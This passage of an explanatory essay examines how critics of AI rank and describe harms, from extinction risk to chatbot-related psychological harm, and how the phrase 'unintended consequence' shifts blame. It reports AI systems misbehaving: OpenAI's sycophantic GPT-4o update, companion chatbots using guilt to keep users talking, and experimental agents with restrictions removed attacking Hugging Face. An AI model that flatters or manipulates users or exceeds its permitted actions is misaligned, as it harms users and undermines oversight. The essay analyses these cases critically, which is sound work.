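# Which Harms Should Critics of AI Put First, and How Should They Describe Them?

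## What are critics of AI disagreeing about?

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) include computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers, journalists, campaigners and some employees of AI companies. They disagree about which harms should come first in the case against AI and which words best describe those harms, but they want many of the same things. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that researchers on both sides of the field's best-known dispute doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, and that both sides support many of the same policies.

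Four harms come up again and again:

- Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.
- Psychological harm from chatbots is damage to a person's mental health, up to and including self-harm, to which conversations with an AI program contribute.
- Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent, including images that AI software generates.
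- Election manipulation is the use of AI to deceive voters or otherwise distort a vote, for instance with a fake recording of a candidate.

Existential risk concerns the future, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Critics usually count the other three as present harms, meaning harms that AI systems already cause or contribute to. Discrimination by automated decision systems is another present harm, and some critics consider it the main one.

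The word "existential" is used in two ways, which can confuse newcomers. In most of the public argument it refers to threats to humanity as a whole, but Bristow and colleagues observe that some researchers apply it to threats to the existence of particular individuals or communities.

### Two communities, and many people outside them

Commentators tend to sort critics into two camps. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) uses "AI ethics community" for researchers who study the immediate effects of AI on individuals, societies and vulnerable groups, and "AI safety community" for those who worry more about threats to humanity's existence, such as a catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people).

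AI ethics and AI safety have different origins. AI ethics grew out of research on biased algorithms, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. AI safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and took much of its direction from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sum up the contrast as one between control and justice. When a system misbehaves, a safety researcher tends to suspect that its designers specified its goal badly. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose interests the goal served, and which old inequalities the system has absorbed and spread.

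Critics of AI disagree partly about facts. Safety researchers generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues consider this one of the roots of the dispute, since people who disagree about the odds will also disagree about urgency and funding. Critics also differ in their values, so two researchers could agree on every probability and still choose different problems. Safety work mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work gives priority to those who already carry most of society's burdens.

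The labels "safety" and "ethics" cause problems. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety matter for the person it gets arrested. "Ethics" has a similar problem, because concern for people who will live centuries from now is also an ethical position. Johnson uses both labels for convenience but warns that researchers hotly contest them and that the boundaries between them are fluid.

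Many researchers also work on both AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller searched papers from twelve AI conferences for safety and ethics keywords, and found that 51% of researchers with at least two relevant papers had used vocabulary from both fields. Keywords are a crude measure, since a safety paper that mentions fairness once would count as mixed. The same analysis also found that researchers mostly chose co-authors from their own field.

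Some critics belong to neither community. Security specialists, open-source programmers, regulators and people in poorer countries all have their own views of AI risk. So do the parents of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm, or a schoolgirl whose classmates have shared a fake nude picture of her. Their complaints come from experience rather than research, and they may have no opinion about superintelligence.

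### What "central" can mean

Critics often call one harm "central" or "the real threat", or say that everything else is a distraction from it. A critic who says this could be making any of four claims.

The most obvious claim is that this harm is the largest. To defend it, a critic needs at least a rough estimate of how many people the harm would affect, how severely, and how likely it is.

A critic may instead mean that the harm results from how companies design or sell the product. Even a harm that affects a few thousand people can be central in this sense if stopping it would require the company to change the product or earn its money differently. The useful evidence is about design decisions, revenue and what happens when a company alters the product.

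Third, the critic may mean that the next hour of campaigning, or the next grant, should go to this harm. Whether it should depends on what other people are already doing and on whether extra effort would achieve anything. A modest problem with a simple fix that lacks only a sponsor can be a better use of the next hour than an enormous problem that nobody knows what to do about.

Finally, the claim may be about persuasion. Some critics lead with a harm because they think it is the best way to win support for restrictions on AI, which can be tested by looking at how audiences respond. A harm can move people because it is easy to picture or could happen to their own children, regardless of how it ranks on other lists.

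People often confuse these claims, partly because they often go together, but a person can accept one without the other, as the case of extinction shows. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, asked Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, about researchers who warn of existential risk. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he answered, but he also worried that the subject was "stealing all the attention" from many other problems, including AI's effect on jobs. Mollick rejected the idea that extinction should get the next unit of everyone's attention, but he did not say whether it was the largest harm, and he could consistently believe that it was.

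In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist of technology Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily M. Bender also asked policymakers to focus on harms other than the end of humanity, but their reason was that this danger is imaginary. Different evidence would weaken their argument and Mollick's, even though the two might seem the same. Strong evidence that AI could kill everyone would undercut Hanna and Bender's reason and leave Mollick's mostly unaffected, while evidence that the public can worry about several things at once would do the reverse.

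A critic could split the claims further without contradicting herself. For example, a campaigner might think that extinction is the largest harm and that it follows from the way AI companies compete. She might still spend this year on chatbots, because her legislature is considering a bill on chatbots and none on extinction. She might also avoid the word "extinction" in speeches because she has noticed that listeners smile when she says it. If someone asked her whether extinction is central, she would have to ask what they meant by "central".

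### From the 2023 statement to the arguments of 2026

The disagreement predates ChatGPT, but it became prominent in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Another group of researchers who also worked on the dangers of AI objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms that the industry was already causing.

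A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, followed on 30 May. Its signatories called for reducing the danger of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Meta's leaders did not sign, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

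The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they acknowledged that people were already discussing many urgent risks from AI, but said it could be difficult to speak up about the most severe ones. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, said more frankly that the organisers hoped to make the subject more respectable to discuss in politics.

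The signatories of the sentence did not ask anyone to neglect present harms. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks the world was grappling with, and said that industry and governments needed to "also" confront the threat to human existence. The signatories made a claim about the size of the extinction risk through their choice of comparisons, and they made a claim about its priority, but they did not say how it should rank against, for example, discrimination in hiring.

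Critics on the other side saw that omission as much of the problem. Hanna and Bender answered the statement with a list of dangers that existing products posed: wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography (AI-made sexual images or video of real people). They added discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Theirs is a version of what researchers call the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms or action on them. Some safety researchers replied that working only on today's algorithmic harms was like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

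By the end of the year the argument had spread to conferences, social media and public wagers between researchers, and some of it had become personal. It never really stopped, but it intensified again in September 2026, after a researcher left Anthropic with a warning and several company heads called for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the researcher's warning.

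The replies repeated the positions of 2023 with new examples. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) traced the executives' warnings to the one-sentence statement. She declined to guess whether they believed their warnings. Either way, she argued, talk of extinction was "highly convenient" for people who would rather not address known harms, and it came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. Branko Marcetic similarly argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that nobody has to wait for a catastrophe, because the havoc is visible now.

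On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle (2026) argued almost the opposite in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, saying that recent reports of AI's destructive power gave people good reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Lennard wrote for The Intercept and Futrelle for The Nation, both left-leaning American publications, so party politics does not explain the split. People on the right also disagree among themselves about extinction.

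### Who answers for a harm, and what would fix it

Governments ask both communities for advice, so, as Johnson notes, the dispute affects which research gets funded, who can use the latest models and what policies legislators adopt. It also affects who gets blamed, because a description of a harm usually suggests who should have prevented it.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and a leading critic of the AI industry, holds companies responsible for their models' failures. In a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon, she mocked the idea that a company's models "went rogue". When a bridge collapses, she said, you ask who built it to be so flimsy, not why it decided to fall. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused company leaders of marketing their systems as "all-knowing" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable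 systems", and of lobbying to police themselves so as to avoid liability under existing laws. Her account implies that those laws already provide much of the remedy.

A safety researcher could accept the comparison with the bridge and still find lawsuits too weak a remedy, because they come after the damage and nobody could sue after an extinction. That researcher would want somebody to inspect the bridge before it opened, or to forbid its construction until engineers knew how to build it.

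The other harms allow similar choices. Misuse is harm that people attribute to someone who uses a system for a purpose its maker disclaims. A side effect is a result that is not the aim of an action or product, whether or not anyone foresaw it. "Unintended consequence" is a related term with its own complications. The table lists some common descriptions of each harm, with the party and the remedy that each description brings to mind.

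| Harm | Description | Responsible party | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Loss of control over a powerful system | AI developers | Research on control, tests before release |
| Existential risk | A reckless race between companies | Company heads and governments | Binding limits, international agreements |
| Existential risk | Exaggerated sales talk | Companies that make the claims | Ordinary consumer and liability law |
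| Psychological harm from chatbots | A side effect in a few vulnerable users | Families, health services, and companies to a lesser degree | Warnings, crisis referrals |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | A result of selling a product that holds attention | The company | Redesign, damages |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Misuse | The person who makes or shares the image | Criminal penalties, removal of images |
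| Non-consensual intimate imagery | A product failure | The company that offers the tool | Built-in blocks, bans on some products |
| Election manipulation | Misuse | Campaigns, tricksters, foreign governments | Election law, sanctions |
| Election manipulation | A failure of the services that make or spread the material | AI companies and social media platforms | Labels, limits on distribution |

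Several descriptions of the same harm can be true at once. A man who makes a fake nude picture of a colleague has wronged her, and the company that sold him an easy way to make it may have wronged her too. Legislators can pursue both. But a headline usually blames one party, and a short bill may cover only one kind of defendant, so the description critics repeat most often can determine who is overlooked.

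Many of these choices reflect a disagreement about how much freedom AI companies have. Bristow and colleagues find that ethics researchers tend to believe developers can reduce the harm they cause, and to hold them accountable for it. Safety researchers put more weight on competition between companies and between countries, which no single developer controls. Critics who think developers can reduce the harm will press executives and engineers to choose differently, while those who emphasize competition will go to governments, because they think a company that stops alone would only lose its lead to a rival.

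## What does it mean to call a harm an unintended consequence?

An unintended consequence is a result that nobody aimed at. Somebody may still have foreseen it, but people often use the phrase as though nobody could have foreseen it. The difference matters for blame, because a company that could not have known about a danger has a much better excuse than one whose staff discussed the danger and released the product anyway.

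### How "unanticipated" became "unintended"

The American sociologist Robert Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" in 1936. He wanted to know why people who act deliberately so often get results they did not expect, and he gave five causes:

- They do not know enough. Some facts are beyond anyone's reach, while others would have come to light if somebody had looked.
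- They make mistakes, for instance by assuming that what worked last time will work again.
- They want the immediate result so much that they ignore whatever else might follow. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest".
- Their values require them to act in a certain way, so they do not stop to consider the results.
- They make a public prediction, and people who hear it change their behaviour, so that it fails to come true.

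In *Digital complicity*, Reagle (2018) finds the first four in the spread of propaganda on Facebook around the 2016 American election. The company's leaders did not know about the problem at first. Propaganda had not troubled them when the network was small, so they assumed it would not when the network had billions of users. They were preoccupied with growth, and their belief in free speech made them reluctant to remove political posts. Reagle does not think any of this excuses them, since people can be ignorant through negligence or because they chose not to find out.

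Merton's 1936 paper was about consequences people failed to foresee. In a later book, *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he used "unintended" and "unanticipated" as if they meant the same thing, and most social scientists followed him. By 2015, a Google Scholar search found about 110,000 results for "unintended consequences" and 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences".

An unintended consequence may still be one that people anticipated. A doctor who prescribes a drug may know that it will make her patient feel sick, even though she does not want it to. Frank de Zwart, a political scientist, has argued that confusing "unintended" with "unanticipated" suits nearly everyone. Scholars can claim to reveal effects that officials missed, and officials avoid a painful conversation about harms they had decided to accept. One of his examples is the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the decisions,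 found that advisers had told the presidents in detail what to expect, although many Americans believed that the presidents had stumbled into the war one small step at a time.

### A conversation about traffic lights

Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, apply this point to people who build technology. They begin with a story in which a feminist scholar meets a colleague to talk about "smart cities", which use sensors and software to manage things like traffic. He is excited about a central control room that could clear the road for ambulances. She worries that the system would make mass surveillance possible, that a hacker could disrupt the whole city at once, and that the sensors would need rare minerals and a lot of labour. She also asks what good it does to reach the hospital faster if the patient then waits for hours.

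"Sure," he says. "There are always unintended consequences." He shrugs and sits back. When she asks why the designers couldn't deal with these problems now, he says policy is somebody else's job, hospitals have a separate budget, and the city must not fall behind other cities.

Parvin and Pollock argue that when the scholar's colleague calls these consequences unintended, he means that they fall outside his specialism. The word ordinarily suggests that nobody realised they would happen, but the scholar has just described them, before anyone has built the control room. By using a word that suggests ignorance, her colleague can agree that the problems exist without accepting that he should do anything about them.

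Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick", a play on the "god trick", the philosopher Donna Haraway's term for claiming to see everything from no particular standpoint. An angel, by contrast, only carries out orders within his own small area, and whatever happens elsewhere is beyond his knowledge or power. This looks modest, but it lets a designer make a decision and leave the results to an ethics board or a legislature. Parvin and Pollock add that designers are usually quick to take credit for good results.

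Their last step concerns how this affects the conversation. Once the man has given the worries a familiar label, the woman seems to be spoiling the fun by repeating what everyone already knows. The two stop discussing other designs, or other ways to help the patient, such as better public transport to reduce congestion.

The story is a composite of conversations Parvin and Pollock have had over the years, so it isn't evidence of how often people use the phrase this way. The man also has a point about the hospital, because long waits there would exist with or without his control room and so are not strictly a consequence of it. Parvin and Pollock reply that ignoring the waiting room when you decide how to speed up ambulances is itself a choice. That seems right as a criticism of the plan, but it is a different complaint from the one about surveillance, because the system would create the surveillance.

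### Intended or not, foreseen or not

De Zwart put the possible combinations in a table and left one cell empty, because people can't aim at a result they haven't thought of. Singh and Kotasthane (2017), in *Differentiating Unintended Consequences From Unanticipated Ones*, filled that cell by noticing that people can get more of a result than they expected. The table below uses the same layout, with a technology example in each cell.

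| | Foreseen | Not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Facebook's early designers built features to take up as much of their users' time as possible | An app's makers want it to be popular, and it attracts ten times as many users as they planned for |
| Not intended | A factory owner installs machines, knowing that they will emit polluting gases | Manufacturers sold refrigerators and spray cans containing chemicals that damaged the ozone layer |

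The Facebook example comes from Sean Parker, the company's first president. Reagle reports Parker saying that he and other founders of social networks understood they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology, "and we did it anyway". The ozone hole is a standard case of an effect nobody foresaw. *Unintended Consequences*, an encyclopedia entry, cites it as an example of what the scientist Henry Pollack calls inadvertent experiments.

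A harm can move from one cell to another. In 1974 chemists warned that the chemicals in spray cans could destroy ozone. After that, a manufacturer who kept selling them could hardly say that no one had raised the possibility. He still did not intend to damage the ozone layer, but he now knew about the danger.

A company can also foresee the kind of harm its product will do without foreseeing how much. Chamath Palihapitiya, who was in charge of user growth at Facebook, said of the company's effect on society that "we kind of knew something bad could happen", though he had not imagined harm on the scale that followed. Singh and Kotasthane similarly argue that an official who approves a factory expecting it to raise emissions by 0.5% has made a different decision from one who expects a rise of 75%.

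### When is it acceptable to cause a harm you foresee?

Philosophers have long answered this question with the principle of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it as the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The entry traces the principle to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that you may kill an attacker in self-defence as long as you do not intend to kill him.

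A common modern example compares two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people who live nearby. The other kills the same number of civilians in order to terrify the rest. Supporters of the principle think that the first pilot may be justified and the second is not. Health Care Ethics USA, a Catholic journal, lists four traditional conditions, all of which an act has to meet:

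1. The act is good in itself, or at least not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect, although she foresees the bad one.
3. The bad effect does not cause the good one.
4. The good effect is in proportion to the bad one.

Someone who defends a product by saying "we never intended that" has met only the second condition. The designers of the traffic control room want ambulances to move faster, and they do not want to spy on anyone. But the system has to track the cars to clear the road, so watching drivers is how it achieves the good result. If the watching is itself a harm, the design may fail the third condition. A defender could reply that the only harm is what the police might later do with the recordings, which the ambulances do not need. That would satisfy the third condition, and the argument would move to the fourth, where it matters whether the city could delete the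 recordings each night.

Philosophers use the term "problem of closeness" for this difficulty in separating what a person does as a means from what is only a side effect. Other critics reject the whole principle because they think only results count and the two pilots have done equal harm. A reader who agrees with them will care about what the designers could have prevented and hardly at all about what they wanted.

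### What people call intentional

People have opinions about who did what on purpose, though most have no theory of double effect. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested these opinions by giving 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story to read. Half of them read about a company chairman whose vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says that he does not care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The other half read the same story, except that the programme helped the environment.

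Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but 77% of those who read about the help said he had not helped it intentionally. His knowledge, motive and indifference were the same in both versions.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people to check whether the result was specific to companies and pollution. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends soldiers there, which moves them either into enemy fire or out of it. In the harmful version, 77% said that he had intentionally put the men in danger. In the helpful version, 70% said that he had not intentionally taken them out of it. Across the two experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, people gave an average of 4.8 for blame in the harmful cases and 1.4 for praise in the helpful ones.

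Other researchers have since found the same result with different stories, languages and groups of people. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) quotes a recent set of human ratings of how intentional a side effect was, which averaged 7.62 for a bad side effect and 4.47 for a good one.

A less interesting explanation is that people may know the harm was not intentional, but say it was because they do not want to seem to excuse the chairman. In 2021, Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood gave people a way to blame him without calling the harm intentional. Their statement said that he had not harmed the environment intentionally, but had done so knowingly and deserved blame. People tended to agree with it. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that people agreed with the blame and merely tolerated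 the claim that the harm was not intentional. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, including one that the chairman was to blame and had acted intentionally, and another that he was to blame but had not acted intentionally. The first was ranked top by 52% and the second by 21%, although both blamed him. In a further study with 250 people, the version that called the harm intentional again got higher ratings.

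"We didn't intend it" may therefore be a weak defence for companies once the public learns that they knew about the harm in advance. The experiments do not show how far this extends, because the chairman in them says he does not care about the harm. Real executives usually say they care a great deal, and audiences have to decide whether to believe them.

### Misuse, accident or structure

So far the person who caused the harm has been easy to identify, but with AI people often argue about that too. People who work on AI risk commonly sort harms into misuse and accidents. Many people, for example, blame misuse for the sexual images users made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. In an accident, the system does something its makers did not want, as when a self-driving car misreads the road.

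Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both descriptions tend to stop at the last step before the harm, which leads people to focus on punishing the user or improving the engineering. They propose that analysts also look at structure, meaning the incentives and pressures around a technology. Some historians think that Europe's railways contributed to the First World War through such pressures. Nobody was misusing the trains and they ran as designed, but the timetables were so tightly connected that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

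Their best example is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

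Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. A structural explanation works best when changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. The Uber case only partly fits, because particular people decided to switch the brake off, and leaving it on would have prevented the crash. The competitive pressure explains why they switched it off and why another team might do something similar.

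The labels also imply different things about blame, though people disagree about what. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complains that talk of accidents absolves developers who should have known better. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he writes. But Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had assigned plenty of blame. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse than "accident" did, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

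Krueger accepted that Shah had a point, but still worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers only need to be more careful, and will miss the incentives that push them to be less careful. It is probably best not to rely on one word to explain a harm, because malice, incompetence and incentives often contribute to the same event. A critic can name the people responsible for each.

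### Side effects of what?

It also helps to know whether the product worked before calling a harm a side effect. Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics, distinguishes technologies that do harm because they work as advertised, on a large scale, from those that do harm because they work less well than people think.

Apple's AirTags, small trackers that help people find their keys, are an example of a product that worked. Men have also slipped them into women's bags to follow the women. Karpf thinks Apple could have predicted this, since the danger is obvious to most people who have ever worried about being followed. His example of a product that did not work is the automated welfare systems in the United States that Virginia Eubanks describes in *Automating Inequality*. These systems produced bad conclusions from bad data, and their workings were hidden from the public. Calling the result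 an unintended consequence of success would be odd, because the systems had failed at their main job.

The remedies also differ. A welfare system that made fewer mistakes would hurt fewer people, but a better tracker would not help a woman who is being tracked. In 2023, Karpf thought that critics of generative AI paid too much attention to what it would do if it worked. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so what happens when they work is a more pressing question now, although a welfare office can still buy one that works badly.

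Critics can also talk about side effects without excusing anyone. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, describes AI's near-term harms as "side effects of reckless experiments" that companies run in pursuit of superintelligence. His main example is an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from an OpenAI experiment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, OpenAI took a common kind of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and let many copies run in a poorly contained environment, hoping for a good result on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental cars onto a motorway and hoping that one avoids a crash long enough to win a contest.

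Nobody in this account wanted to attack Hugging Face, but Newport still calls the behaviour negligent and the harm entirely avoidable. A reader of his essay objected that companies have to test such agents because rivals and criminals will run them anyway. That justifies running the tests, but it hardly excuses poor containment.

### In defence of the phrase

Some effects cannot be predicted. Merton thought society was sometimes too complicated for anyone to work out what an action would lead to. A critic who assumes every harm was foreseeable will treat honest people as liars. In hindsight, a warning can seem much clearer than it did among the other warnings that came to nothing.

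In *From unintended to unconsidered*, Bowles accepts that designers will never foresee every harm, but he doubts that most of them have tried. He points out that technology teams readily predict how many servers they will need if millions of people use a product, then say that nobody can imagine the social effects of so many people using it. He prefers to call these effects "unconsidered". The word fits cases where nobody looked for harms, but it would be unfair to a team that looked hard and missed one.

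Courts also have good reasons to ask what people intended. Someone who runs over a pedestrian on purpose has done something worse than a driver who was looking at his phone, even if the injuries are the same. Broadly, a person is reckless if she knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason, and negligent if she fails to take the care she owed to others. Calling a harm "unintended" rules out only intent, and leaves open whether someone was reckless or negligent, or whether nobody was at fault.

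The law can treat a harm as intended even if the person who caused it did not want it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) discusses a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that he will. If the law excused him because their deaths were a side effect, almost anyone accused of a crime could use a similar defence. Lawyers therefore have the idea of oblique intent, which treats some near-certain side effects as intended. The paper adds that the idea needs limits, because otherwise every side effect of every action could make somebody a criminal.

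The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin have a formula for the blame that falls on people who contribute to somebody else's wrongdoing. In Reagle's summary it is:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people acted freely and on what they knew or should have known. Facebook did not share the purpose of the propagandists who used it, so the second part of the formula is zero, but the first part may still be large. If the company had been unable to find out about the propaganda, its responsibility would be zero, and so would the blame. Nobody can put reliable numbers into the formula, but it is useful because it shows how little a company achieves by proving that it had no bad purpose.

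### Four questions to ask about any harm

The best evidence of whether anyone foresaw a harm is what people wrote down before it happened, such as internal warnings, test results and letters from outsiders. If there is no such evidence, the next question is whether anybody had the job of looking for possible harms. A company that never asked the people most likely to suffer can truthfully say that it did not know, but its failure to ask may be the negligence that a court or a critic should object to.

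Knowing who profits from the cause of a harm helps you judge whether to expect the company to fix it without outside pressure. Apple earns money when people buy trackers, but it gains little from stalkers in particular, and it can act against them without giving up its business. A company has a different incentive if it earns more when users cannot put its product down, which is why critics ask how chatbot companies make their money. Even then, the profit does not prove that anyone wanted the harm.

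It matters whether an easy fix was available. Uber's engineers, for example, had a working emergency brake and turned it off. If a simple change would have prevented most of the harm while taking little away from the people who benefit, it is very hard to argue that the benefits justified the harm. Sometimes there is no such change, and the choice may be between accepting the harm and withdrawing the product. A company is entitled to point this out, but it should be able to say what it tried.

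A company that carries on as before after hearing about a harm can no longer claim ignorance, even if it can still say the harm is unintended. Apple responded to complaints about stalking by alerting people when somebody else's AirTag was travelling with them, although at first the alerts mainly protected people who owned Apple products. For any company, it is worth finding out when the first credible report was made, who received it, and how long the product stayed the same afterwards.

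## Is psychological harm from chatbots a by-product or a result of the business model?

Critics who blame the business model say that AI companies design chatbots to please people and keep them coming back, and that this design hurts vulnerable users. Others say that chatbots help most users, and that the harm is a by-product that falls on a few who were already ill or desperate. The two sides may agree about what a chatbot wrote to a particular person but disagree about why it wrote those things and whether the company would lose money by preventing the harm.

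The psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student co-author stated the first view bluntly in *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). They wrote that companies' highest priority had been to maximise engagement (how much and how often people use a product) and that making chatbots safe would conflict with profit. They cited a general business guide for the claim about priorities and called their collection of cases "necessarily anecdotal". Parts of the argument have better evidence, some of it from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

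### From a thumbs-up to an attachment

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by scoring its responses to prompts and adjusting it so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. The score can reflect whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The more weight developers give to users' approval, the more the model will do whatever wins it. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so the result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

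Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relied on ratings like these would conclude that the flattering chatbot was the better product.

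Long conversations can make this worse. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including any strange idea it has already gone along with. Its safeguards can also weaken. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, yet give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. Memory, a feature that carries details from one chat into another, lets a shared belief or a feeling of friendship outlast a single conversation. Someone who comes to prefer the chatbot's company may then see less of the people who would have disagreed with him.

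How much a company gains from longer conversations depends on how it makes money. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee brings in nothing extra by talking for another hour, and uses computing power the company has to pay for. But the company wants subscribers to renew, and it wants free users to return every day, because some will start paying and because investors watch the number of users. Advertising gives a company a more direct reason to want people's time, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026.

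Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, shows how growth can matter before a company has any income. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue.

Some companion apps go further than flattery. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of six popular apps. In more than a third, the chatbot replied with a guilt-inducing remark, a hint that the user would miss something, or a similar tactic. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. One of the six apps, sold as a wellness product, showed none of this behaviour, so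 a companion chatbot can evidently function without it.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of sycophancy comes from OpenAI's own account. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

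OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together, the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting it. Memory also seemed to make the effect worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

OpenAI had chances to notice the sycophancy before it released the update. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some expert testers said that the update "felt" slightly off. But the checks a model had to pass before release didn't include a test for sycophancy. The automated test results were good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions.

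By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that desirable qualities such as being supportive could have "unintended side effects". The flattery was probably unintended, but OpenAI had anticipated the general problem and had not assigned anyone to check for it before a launch.

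The episode shows that training on approval can produce sycophancy, and that a company may release a sycophantic model because people like it. OpenAI did not mention revenue in its account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that people in the trial had been more likely to come back to the new version each day, which ties the episode more closely to the business. Still, OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A company that cared only about engagement would have had a reason to keep it, at least until the public complaints became too embarrassing.

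### What families and companies say in court

Families who sue chatbot companies usually argue that the product's design is defective. This helps their case because American law protects speech much more strongly than it protects dangerous products.

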